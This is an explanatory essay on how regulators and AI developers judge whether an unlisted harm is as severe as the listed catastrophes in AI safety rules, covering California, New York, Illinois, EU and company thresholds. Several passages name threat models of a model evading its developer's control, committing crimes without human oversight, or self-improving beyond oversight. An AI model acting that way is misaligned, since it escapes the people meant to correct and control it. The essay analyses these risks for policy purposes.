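# Judging whether dissimilar harms are comparably severe for safety thresholds

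## What the question is and which rules raise it

Safety rules for advanced AI usually start from a short list of disasters that a legislature or company considers grave enough to justify special precautions, typically an attack with a chemical or biological weapon or a crippling cyberattack. The firm that builds an AI model must then work out whether the model could help cause one. Some rules also cover any other harm as severe as those listed. Under these rules, the firm must also decide whether a very different harm, such as months without reliable electricity across a region or the theft of a whole country's medical records, is as severe as a chemical attack.

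### The clause in SB 1047

The problem appears most directly in a bill that never became law. In August 2024 California's legislators passed SB 1047, formally the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which was aimed mainly at developers of models costing more than $100 million to train. Its central term was "critical harm", which had four parts:

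- (A) mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- (B) mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for;
- (C) mass casualties, or damage of the same amount, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
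- (D) "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity to the first three.

The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and it would have let the state's Attorney General sue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, so no court had to interpret part (D). If he had signed it, any developer dealing with an unusual hazard would have faced the question as a legal matter.

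Part (D) contains two tests. The harm must first be a harm to public safety and security, and it must then be about as severe as those in (A) to (C). A mass violation of privacy might fail the first test, however severe it was. Unlike (A) to (C), part (D) does not restrict how the harm comes about, so the harm need not involve a weapon, a cyberattack or a crime.

The standard for the second test is more precise for some harms than for others. The bill neither defines "mass casualties" nor gives a number for it. The $500 million threshold is clear, but it applies only to (B) and (C). A developer comparing an unlisted harm with the listed ones would therefore have known fairly exactly how much property damage was enough, but would have had to guess how many deaths were.

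The wording also changed as the bill moved through the legislature. In the March 2024 version, as summarised in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the last item was "other comparably severe threats to public safety and security". People call a threat severe because it would be terrible or because it is imminent, and often for both reasons. The final text is more precise because it refers to "harms" of comparable severity, which concerns only the outcome, and specifies which harms to compare with.

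In the comments under *Guide to SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that even in the tighter version, courts could easily stretch the phrase about other grave harms to situations its supporters did not have in mind. Another was confident that judges would hold to the text. The comments carry little weight as legal opinion, but the disagreement is real. "Comparable severity" narrows the clause only if there is an accepted way to compare harms, and SB 1047 did not supply one.

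### Severity, likelihood and risk

Severity is how bad an outcome would be if it happened, likelihood is how probable it is, and risk combines the two. Suppose a gas release would kill 200 people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening this year, while a fault in hospital dosing software would kill 4 people and has a 1 in 10 chance. The gas release is fifty times as severe, but multiplying deaths by probability gives 0.2 expected deaths for the release and 0.4 for the software fault. By that measure, the fault is the larger risk.

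SB 1047 treated severity and likelihood separately. Severity determined whether something was a critical harm, and likelihood then helped determine whether the risk of that harm was unreasonable. A developer who argues that a harm would never happen therefore hasn't answered whether it is comparably severe.

A listed harm is one that a law or company framework names, such as a mass-casualty chemical attack. An unlisted harm is one the rule does not name, so somebody must compare its severity with that of the listed harms. The right comparison is with the reference level, the least severe outcome that the rule already counts as grave enough. For a cyberattack under part (B), the reference level was $500 million of damage, and an assessor who pictures a ruined city instead will set the threshold far too high.

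An assessor making the comparison needs a consequence profile, which is a written account of the deaths, injuries, financial losses, lost services and damage to rights that one scenario would cause, including how long they last and who bears them. If the profile and the reference level are in different units, the assessor also needs an exchange rate, which is the amount of one kind of harm that counts as equal to one unit of another, such as dollars per death.

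### Closed lists in California, New York and Illinois

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models), and a second bill, SB 53, followed its recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the bill as much narrower than its predecessor. SB 53 omits the clause on comparable severity and centres on disclosure, requiring large developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk".

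AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, has the full definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property damage or losses of more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing one of a few things:

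- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The list is closed, so an outcome that clears the numerical line must also come about in a listed way, however severe it is. If a model recommends wrong drug doses to supervised hospital staff and thereby kills 300 people, the toll is about six times the statutory number. The case still appears to fall outside the definition, because the model gave no help with a weapon, acted under human oversight and did not evade anyone's control. A model that steals $1.1 billion without human oversight falls inside it, even if nobody is hurt. California's legislators were choosing which kinds of event they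 wanted frontier developers to report on, and severity was only part of that choice, so the definition does not imply that they thought the theft worse than the deaths.

SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already public in substantially similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from combinations of software to which the model did not materially contribute. These exclusions don't concern the severity of the harm, but another does. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that a fall in the value of equity does not count as property loss. A model-driven market crash could therefore wipe out far more than $1 billion in share value without coming near the threshold for property loss.

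New York adopted the same definition as California by amending an earlier law. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, set the threshold at 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that Hochul signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) changes the threshold to more than fifty people dead or seriously injured, or more than one billion dollars in damage, from a single incident involving the same conduct that California lists. In July 2026, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues still gave New York's threshold as the old figure of 100 people in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

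Their subject was the third of these laws, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It repeats the definition almost word for word. The act takes effect at the start of 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor begin in 2028.

Developers and regulators can tell in advance what a closed list covers, but the list becomes outdated. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer every year and recommend updates. This review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the legislature has to notice any new kind of disaster and amend the statute to include it.

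A closed list still requires comparing unlike harms, but its drafters do this once, when they write it. The three state laws count a serious injury the same as a death, and they set a threshold in people alongside one in dollars, which implies an exchange rate between the two. The words "single incident" also exclude losses that build up from many small events. Anyone who uses 50 people or $1 billion as a reference level also adopts these choices.

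### The open list in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union took the other approach. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover some 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

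The AI Act's term is "systemic risk", and Measure 2.1 of the Code sets out how a provider must look for such risks:

1. The provider compiles a list of risks that could stem from its model and could be systemic. It works from five broad types in Appendix 1: risks to public health, to safety, to public security, to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. It must take account of outside research and incident data, of what it knows about its own and similar models, including near misses, and of anything relevant that the EU's AI Office or its scientific panel has communicated.
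2. It analyses the characteristics of each risk on the list, such as its nature and its sources. Sources include what the model can do and how it tends to behave.
3. On the strength of that analysis it decides which of the risks are systemic.
4. To these it adds four specified risks, whatever the analysis showed: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

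The provider then writes scenarios for each systemic risk, estimates the risk, and decides whether it is acceptable.

The second step is the one that matters for an unlisted harm. Appendix 1 divides the characteristics to consider into essential and contributing ones. The essential ones come from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through its reach or through actual or foreseeable damage to health, safety, security, rights or society. The impact must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products built on it.

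Six contributing characteristics strengthen the case but are not necessary: the risk grows with the model's capabilities, it grows with the model's reach, it unfolds fast, it cascades into other harms, its damage is difficult or impossible to reverse, and a few actors or events can set it off.

Only one of the essential characteristics, significant impact, is directly about severity, and the Code doesn't quantify it. The requirement about capabilities concerns the cause of harm, and the one about the value chain concerns how harm spreads. Among the contributing characteristics, whether damage can be reversed and whether it cascades plainly affect how bad an outcome is, but whether a handful of people could trigger it has more to do with how likely it is.

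The Code treats unlisted harms differently from SB 1047. Part (D) of SB 1047 used the listed harms as the standard, and any other harm had to match them in severity. The Code includes four specified risks automatically, and a fifth has to meet the general description but need not resemble the four. A provider could still reasonably ask whether a candidate risk is as severe as, say, a major cyberattack to help decide what counts as "significant", but the Code does not require it to.

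Under one of the Code's recitals, signatories are to read Appendix 1 in doubtful cases in good faith and in light of both the probability and the severity of harm. A moderately severe harm that is nearly certain could therefore qualify because of its probability, which part (D) would not have allowed. The EU rule also covers a wider range of possible harms, since fundamental rights and society as a whole go well beyond public safety and security. It is therefore likely to require more hard comparisons between harms with less in common.

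The drafters justify an open list by the rapid pace of AI development, which the same recital cites as a reason to interpret the chapter by its purpose, so that it stays relevant. One objection is that the provider makes the first judgment about its own model and has little commercial reason to find a fifth risk. OpenAI's practice gives that objection some support. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as the company's public compliance document for both SB 53 and the EU Code. It describes a structured process for identifying systemic risks, then addresses the four categories the Code already specifies: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The process may have considered other harms and rejected them for good reasons, but the published framework adds none to the Code's list.

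### What the companies track

The same framework shows where comparison becomes hard in practice. OpenAI estimates severity and probability for three of its four categories. For the fourth, harmful manipulation, which includes election interference and influence operations, it says it is in the early stages of developing an approach, and it has set no risk tiers. Its stated reason is that monitoring after release suits many of these risks better than testing before it, but that doesn't establish how severe they are. Harmful manipulation is the category least like a mass-casualty attack. It affects what people believe and how they vote, and deaths and repair costs don't measure those effects well.

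In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework and tied it to "expected harm at severe scale" (Google DeepMind, 2025). Expected harm is a measure of risk that already includes probability, while "severe scale" concerns severity.

OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a much higher bar. Under its definition, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI explains that it set the bar high so that the gravest risks get proportionate attention, and that its other safeguards deal with lesser harms. When it published the newer framework, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so both definitions are in use.

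| Rule | People | Money | Harms not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million, for (B) and (C) only | Included if they are grave harms to public safety and security and comparably severe |
| California SB 53, New York, Illinois | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Excluded |
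| EU Code of Practice | No number | No number | Included if the provider's analysis finds them systemic |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | OpenAI can add a capability that meets five criteria |

The gap between the second and fourth rows is large. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" only $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times the statutory one in people and 200 times in money. A weapon that killed 500 people would be catastrophic under SB 53 but would not count as severe harm under the Preparedness Framework. The same company can therefore reach different answers about whether an unlisted harm is "comparably severe", depending on which document it applies.

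Small differences in wording also matter. The newer framework paraphrases the statutory threshold as more than 50 fatalities, but California's statute also counts serious injuries. An incident that killed 20 people and seriously injured 40 would exceed the threshold in the statute but not the one in the paraphrase.

Severity is only one of five criteria OpenAI uses to decide which capabilities to follow most closely. A capability that creates a risk meeting all five becomes a Tracked Category, so OpenAI measures it at each covered release and prepares safeguards in advance. OpenAI drew the criteria partly from a framework of Meta's. The severity criterion requires at least one plausible scenario in which the capability could severely harm thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

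Three of the other criteria don't concern how bad the outcome is. The risk must be plausible, which requires only a traceable causal path from the capability to the harm and so is a weak test of likelihood. It must be measurable, meaning that OpenAI has or can build tests that closely track the potential for harm. The third criterion tests how much difference frontier AI makes. It requires the risk to be "net new", so that nobody could have caused the outcome, at that scale or cost or with that kind of perpetrator, using the tools of about 2021.

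The remaining criterion, "instantaneous or irremediable", requires that the harm either strike at once or be impossible to remedy by any feasible means. Irremediability is part of severity, because harm that nobody can repair is worse, other things equal. It is less clear whether speed is also part of severity. A harm that strikes at once leaves no time to respond, but it is not clearly more severe than one that kills the same number of people over ten years.

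Under these criteria, a harm can be as severe as any on the list and still be left off. Nuclear weapons were in part (A) of SB 1047 and are in all three state laws, yet the Preparedness Framework makes nuclear and radiological capability only a Research Category, an area that OpenAI studies without tracking it fully. OpenAI probably considers a nuclear explosion severe enough, and the newer framework points to other obstacles. Much of the necessary information is classified, so the development of nuclear weapons cannot be fully studied outside government, and a would-be builder faces physical barriers such as obtaining fissile material. An assessor who read the tracked list as a severity ranking would place nuclear weapons below cyberattacks.

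The list can also mislead in the other direction. One of the three Tracked Categories is AI self-improvement, the ability of a system to speed up AI research, including research on itself. OpenAI's table of categories gives a possible toll of millions of deaths for a novel biological weapon, but no toll for self-improvement. The concern with self-improvement is that new capabilities and risks could emerge faster than the company can oversee them, perhaps to the point where humans lose control of the system. That may well be as bad as a pandemic, but it is a different kind of harm, and to put it on the same list OpenAI had to judge that it could be as severe. The table doesn't explain how OpenAI reached that judgment.

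## Setting the reference level and describing the unlisted harm

The assessor first finds the reference level, which is the minimum severity the rule covers. A rule that covers a nerve agent released in a full stadium also covers some smaller chemical attacks, and an unlisted harm has to match only the least severe of them.

### The least severe outcome that already counts

The minimum is often lower than it first appears. The three state laws count a serious injury the same as a death, so the mildest outcome that exceeds their casualty threshold is 51 serious injuries and no deaths. The mildest outcome that exceeds their monetary threshold is slightly more than $1 billion in property loss with nobody hurt.

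The minimum also depends on which duty applies. SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks, for which the reference level is 51 serious injuries. It also requires them to report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. In AGORA's copy of the statute, these incidents include loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, so the reference level for reporting this kind of incident is one injury.

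The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, removes the injury condition, so loss of control counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. But it keeps California's thresholds for catastrophic risk, 50 people and $1 billion. A draft federal bill from the AI company Anthropic uses the same thresholds.

Where a rule has one threshold in people and another in money, dividing the money by the people gives an implied exchange rate.

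| Rule | People dead or seriously injured | Money | Implied rate per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York, Illinois, FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| New York's RAISE Act as first signed | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | $10 million |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million | $10 million if "mass" means 50, $5 million if it means 100 |
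| OpenAI Preparedness Framework | "Thousands", read as 2,000 | "Hundreds of billions", read as $200 billion | $100 million |
| EU Code of Practice | No number | No number | None |

I calculated the rates in the last column by dividing the dollar threshold by the number of people. None of these rules contains a rate, and the drafters may never have intended one. A legislator could have chosen 50 people because it seemed a large number of victims, and $1 billion because it is a round figure, without asking whether the two were equally bad. The $20 million is of the same order of magnitude as the official values that US agencies put on preventing a death, but that could be a coincidence.

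OpenAI's rate is especially uncertain because it is based on two vague phrases. It is about $22 million, close to the statutory rate, if we assume 9,000 people and $200 billion, but $450 million if we assume 2,000 people and $900 billion. Citing $100 million as OpenAI's price for a life therefore reads far too much into the wording.

The rates are also per casualty, not per death. If a serious injury is a tenth as bad as a death, 50 serious injuries are as bad as five deaths, and equating them with $1 billion implies $200 million per death. If all 50 people die, the rate is $20 million per death. The same threshold therefore implies rates per death that differ by a factor of ten, depending on whether the 50 people are seriously injured or killed.

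Inflation changes the rates too. SB 1047 provided for yearly inflation adjustments to its $500 million figure from 2026, but SB 53 does not adjust its $1 billion figure. At 3% inflation, $1 billion in ten years would buy what about $744 million buys now, so the implied rate would fall from $20 million to about $15 million in today's money. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds for computing power and company size, partly to allow for inflation, but not its harm figures.

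Another difficulty is that the two thresholds apply separately. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) mocked Anthropic's draft because 49 deaths and $999 million of damage apparently wouldn't be a problem. At the implied rate, 49 deaths are equivalent to $980 million, so an incident with both losses would total almost $2 billion. That is nearly twice the reference level, yet the incident would miss both thresholds. Under a closed list, the developer has to accept this result. But part (D) of SB 1047 concerned the severity of a harm as a whole, and an assessor applying a similar clause has good reason to combine the two losses.

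### Anthropic's draft bill and the case for a fixed floor

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on October 16, 2026, while the company was circulating it in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a narrow power to block a model's release or use. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, exceed one of the two thresholds, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

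In SB 53, California's figures help determine which risks a developer must assess and disclose, whereas in the draft they determine when the government may stop a model. A threshold that suits one purpose may not suit the other. Unnecessary disclosure takes up some staff time, while a mistaken order to withdraw a model could cost a company a large part of its revenue. But failing to block a dangerous model could lead directly to deaths.

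Many critics objected more to the conditions attached to the figures than to the figures themselves. According to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), officials would also have to establish that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called the requirements an "absurdly high bar". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writes that the court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. The judge would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

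Other critics attacked the idea of a numerical threshold. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports the complaint that the draft lets technology firms dictate acceptable body counts and put a price on human life. The objection to pricing life applies equally to the state laws, since readers can divide dollars by people in any rule that has thresholds for both. The objection to firms setting the threshold is more specific to Anthropic. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, warns that regulated companies tend to propose standards they can meet.

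Neely nevertheless credits the draft with a test that a court can enforce, which he considers more useful than voluntary principles. He also notes that a threshold for blocking a model doesn't imply that smaller harms are acceptable. That seems right, since a fire service that sends a helicopter only to large fires still cares about small ones. Obernolte made a related case for the FRONTIER Act in his office's announcement, where he promised developers "clear rules of the road". A fixed threshold also makes it harder for officials to use a safety power for other ends. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework behind the draft, calls for a power to block dangerous models but warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed" regulation.

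Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the thresholds as California's and said they would not absolve companies of liability or restrict the government's other tools. The claim about other tools is hard to reconcile with the ban on suspension by any other agency, though Cimino also said national security authorities and export controls would remain. He conceded it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that they had always been a compromise between industry, which wanted them higher, and people worried about AI, who wanted them lower. On this account, the figures reflect bargaining power at least as much as any finding about severity.

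Anthropic has promised to rewrite the parts of the draft that override state laws. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the document as short of a formal bill and says he had not read it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). If Congress adopted the draft's approach, the floor would apply only to the listed causes, so an unlisted harm could not trigger the blocking power no matter how many people it killed.

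### Whether the harm must also be similar in kind

Under an open clause, an assessor who has found the reference level still has to ask whether an unlisted harm must resemble the listed ones in kind as well as in severity. American courts often approach such questions with *ejusdem generis* (Latin for "of the same kind"), the presumption that a general phrase following a list of specific things covers only things similar in nature.

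In *Circuit City Stores v. Adams* (2001), for instance, the US Supreme Court interpreted a law that exempted the employment contracts of "seamen, railroad employees, or any other class of workers" engaged in interstate commerce. Read alone, the final phrase could cover much of the American workforce. The Court held that it covered only transportation workers, because seamen and railroad employees both work in transportation.

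This principle is hard to apply to part (D) of SB 1047 because the listed harms have several things in common. They all involve large losses, and most involve either violence or attacks on physical systems. A vast fraud could qualify if the common feature is large loss, but not if it is violence or physical destruction. The principle requires a court to look for a common feature but doesn't specify how broadly to describe it.

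One could also argue that the principle had little to add, because Part (D) already specified that the unlisted harm had to be similar in severity and limited it to harms to public safety and security. A legislature that wanted a closer resemblance could have written "similar harms". Still, "public safety and security" is a loose phrase, and a judge would probably have looked at the list to decide what it meant.

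Readers of an online forum argued over nearly this question in 2024. One asked whether the bill would cover deepfake pornography and fraud with cloned voices. The reader reasoned that some frauds could cause $500 million of damage, and that a jury might well award that much if someone used a model to make sexual images of thousands of children. Another participant offered to bet at two to one that no court would treat such images as comparable to the listed harms. A third found it hard to imagine a court stretching part (D) to cover something so different in kind. The first reader thought comparable severity simply meant $500 million of damage.

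The sceptics were probably right about part (D), but the questioner could have turned to part (C) instead. An automated service that made the images and blackmailed its victims might act with limited human oversight and commit extortion, which would bring it under part (C). It would then be a listed harm once the damage reached $500 million, and nobody would need to compare it with a chemical attack. An assessor should therefore check whether an unusual harm is already on the list before treating it as unlisted.

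Someone in the discussion also cited a California ruling that bees could be "fish" under the state's endangered species law, as a warning about how freely courts can interpret words. Another participant replied that the statute defined fish to include invertebrates, so the court was following the text. SB 1047 did not define "other grave harms", which left a judge with more freedom. The supporters' campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, offers some evidence for a narrow reading, since it describes the bill as focused on weapons of mass destruction and on AI systems that cause $500 million of damage through cyberattacks or autonomous crime. But a court would give a campaign page little weight, and the page could not have removed part (D) from the bill.

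International lawyers have worked through a similar comparison in more detail. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, written by a group of experts under the lawyer Michael Schmitt. The experts consider a cyber operation a use of force, which the UN Charter generally prohibits, when its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. They took the phrase from the International Court of Justice, which had used it in a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States to separate armed attacks from lesser border incidents.

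This test works the same way as comparing an unlisted harm with a reference level. A cyber operation that opens a dam must have consequences comparable to those of conventional operations that already qualify, including the smaller ones, but it does not have to resemble a bombing raid.

The manual gives eight factors that governments are likely to consider, building on criteria that Schmitt proposed in 1999:

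- severity, meaning the amount of harm to people, property and important national interests;
- immediacy, or how soon the consequences appear;
- directness, or how short the causal chain is;
- invasiveness, or how far the operation intrudes into protected systems;
- how easily people can measure the effects;
- whether the operation has a military character;
- how closely a state is involved;
- whether international law generally permits acts of that type, as it does propaganda and espionage.

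The experts considered severity the most important factor. They held that physical harm to people or property, beyond a trivial amount, is enough on its own to make an operation a use of force, and that mere inconvenience is never enough. Most of the other factors help a government decide how to classify an operation but don't make its consequences worse. A power cut is equally severe for the people affected whether a criminal or an army caused it. An assessor comparing harms should use the manual's method but leave out the factors specific to the law of force.

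The experts also had trouble comparing unlike harms. They could not agree on whether a cyber operation that crashed a major stock exchange would be an armed attack, a graver category than a use of force. Some did not accept that purely financial loss was the right kind of damage, while others thought the consequences would be catastrophic enough. To compare effects, they still had to decide which effects count. The FRONTIER Act addresses a version of this question by excluding falls in the value of equity from the bill's definition of property.

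### Writing the consequence profile

After setting the reference level, the assessor can describe the unlisted harm in a consequence profile. The profile's totals depend on five boundaries: what counts as one event, how long to keep counting, what would have happened without AI, whether to include knock-on effects, and which version of the scenario to describe. It is best to fix all five before adding anything up, because anyone who already knows the totals can choose boundaries that give a convenient answer.

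In an invented case based on the forum dispute, a criminal group uses an AI model to make sexual deepfakes from people's social media photographs and threatens to publish them unless the victims pay. Over 18 months it targets 200,000 people, of whom 50,000 pay an average of $3,000, or $150 million in total. Thirty victims die by suicide and 90 survive attempts with serious injuries. The assessor works under an open clause and uses the state laws' threshold of more than 50 people as the reference level.

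With 120 people dead or seriously injured, the harm is well above that level. Each later row in this table changes one boundary and leaves the others unchanged.

| Boundary | Choice | Dead or seriously injured | More than 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original profile | The whole 18-month campaign in a reasonable worst case, with knock-on effects and nothing subtracted | 120 | Yes |
| One event | Each victim's case is a separate event | 1 at most | No |
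| Time horizon | Count the first six months only | 40 | No |
| Baseline | Subtract 75 casualties that extortion without AI would have caused | 45 | No |
| Knock-on effects | Exclude suicides and suicide attempts | 0 | No |
| Version of the scenario | Typical case, in which police stop the group after three months | 20 | No |

Any one of these changes reverses the verdict, partly because the casualty estimates are close to the threshold. If the campaign were ten times as large, changing the time horizon, changing the baseline or using the typical case would give 400, 450 or 200 casualties respectively, all above the threshold. Treating each victim as a separate event would still give at most one casualty per event, and excluding knock-on effects would still give zero. These last two boundaries can exclude a harm of any size, so they need the most careful justification.

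The existing rules give limited help in defining an event. California's SB 1047 covered "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks", which would have allowed a developer to add up the losses from linked attacks. SB 53 requires a single incident but does not define one. If a group uses the same AI-written tool against 30 water companies and does $40 million of damage to each, the total is $1.2 billion. That exceeds SB 53's threshold if the campaign counts as one incident, but each attack alone falls far below it. For a safety assessment, it makes sense to group losses with the same perpetrator and method, because the same safeguard could have prevented them all.

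The time horizon should be the same for both harms. A radiological weapon may cause cancers decades after it is used, and extortion may lead to suicides months later. Counting ten years of consequences for the unlisted harm but only the first week for the listed one would make the unlisted harm look worse than it is. The reverse mistake is probably more common, since the slow effects of an unfamiliar harm are easy to overlook.

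The assessor has to choose between a gross figure, which counts every casualty the AI-enabled event causes, and a net figure, which subtracts the baseline of casualties that would have occurred anyway. SB 53's threshold appears to be gross, because it concerns deaths and injuries to which a model would "materially contribute". Comparing a net figure of 45 with a gross threshold of 50 would therefore understate the relative severity of the unlisted harm. The profile can give both figures, but the comparison with SB 53's threshold should use the gross one.

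A net figure also needs a baseline, either a date or a set of tools. OpenAI measures a model's help with known biological and chemical threats against the tools available in 2021, but it measures AI self-improvement against what its own researchers could do in 2024. A fixed date keeps the net harm from shrinking merely because other companies release similar models. If the baseline moved forward each year, every developer could eventually claim that its model adds almost nothing.

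The two California texts both exclude public information, but they differ on which AI models count as alternative sources. SB 53 excludes information that people can find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't claim the exclusion by showing that a competitor's foundation model would give the same answer. SB 1047 excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from anything other than a "covered" model, a category limited mainly to very expensive models. A cheap image generator could therefore have counted as an alternative source, and one forum participant gave that as a reason why deepfakes would fall outside the bill.

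Knock-on effects are harder to handle because they have no natural end. Extortion may lead to a suicide, the suicide to a parent's depression, and the depression to a lost job. The assessor can reasonably include an effect when there is evidence that harms of this type usually produce it, and list effects with weaker evidence separately, without adding them to the total. Leaving out all indirect effects would be arbitrary, since many of the deaths from a cyberattack on a hospital are indirect too. The attack disables computers, and patients die because their treatment is late.

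The assessor also has to describe the unlisted harm by the same kind of case as the listed harm, either the typical case or the reasonable worst case, which is the worst version that planners still consider plausible. OpenAI's severity criterion requires only one plausible scenario in which a capability causes severe harm, which is close to a reasonable worst case. If a company judges bioweapons by that standard and deepfake extortion by its typical results, bioweapons will look worse partly because of the method. The probability of the worst case belongs in the risk assessment, after the assessor has compared severity.

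A completed profile can still omit harms that nobody thought to count. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) offer a useful check, under which companies judge the severity of a human rights impact by its scale, scope and irremediable character. Scale is how grave the impact is for each person affected, and scope is how many people it affects. An impact is irremediable to the extent that nobody can restore the victims to a situation at least equivalent to their earlier one. The UN human rights office's guide to the principles explains that an impact can be severe on one of these grounds alone.

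In the deepfake case, this check shows that the casualty count covers the 120 people who died or suffered serious injuries but omits the other 199,880 victims. Many of them would live with fear and humiliation, and some would lose relationships or jobs. The harm to each of them is less grave than a death, but its scope is enormous, and it is partly irremediable because nobody can reliably remove every copy of an image from the internet. A profile that recorded only deaths, serious injuries and the $150 million in payments would miss most of what the group did.

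However, the principles do not provide a cutoff. They are meant to help a company decide which of its human rights impacts to address first, and their commentary treats severity as relative to the company's other impacts. An assessor can use them to establish that 200,000 people suffered a lasting violation of their privacy and dignity, but not to determine how many such violations are as bad as 51 serious injuries.

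## Putting deaths, injuries and illness on one measure: public health

A consequence profile may list 30 deaths, 90 serious injuries and thousands of cases of depression lasting months. To compare it with a listed harm, the assessor has to decide how many of those cases of depression are as bad as one death. Health officials routinely make comparisons like this because they must divide money between diseases that kill, such as measles, and conditions that mostly disable, such as back pain.

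### Disability-adjusted life years

Their main measure of lost health is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). One DALY is one lost year of healthy life, and the total for an event has two parts:

- **Years of life lost** = deaths × remaining life expectancy at the age of death
- **Years lived with disability** = cases × disability weight × duration in years

The disability weight runs from 0, for full health, to 1, for a loss of health as bad as being dead. Living for four years with a condition weighted 0.25 counts as one DALY, the same as dying a year early.

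Most analysts take their weights from the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates how much health people lose to each cause. The current edition, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (Hay, Ong and colleagues, 2025), covers 204 countries and territories. Ten health experts set the project's first large set of weights in 1996. After critics objected to relying on so few people, the project turned to the general public. More than 60,000 people have now contributed, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*.

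*The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum* describes the surveys, which covered nine countries and an open website. Respondents read plain descriptions of two health states, each 35 words or fewer, and picked the healthier one. The more respondents agree, the further apart the two states are in severity. These answers show how severe the states are relative to each other but not relative to death, so the researchers also asked people to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent illness. If preventing 2,000 cases of a lifelong illness seems as beneficial as preventing 1,000 deaths, the implied weight of the illness is 0.5.

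The global weights below come from *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon et al., 2015), and later editions have largely kept them. The Korean weights are those used in *Estimation of Years Lived with Disability Using a Prevalence-Based Approach*.

| Health state | Global weight | Korean weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mild depression | 0.145 | 0.551 |
| Moderate depression | 0.396 | 0.756 |
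| Severe depression | 0.658 | 0.838 |
| Acute schizophrenia | 0.778 | 0.836 |

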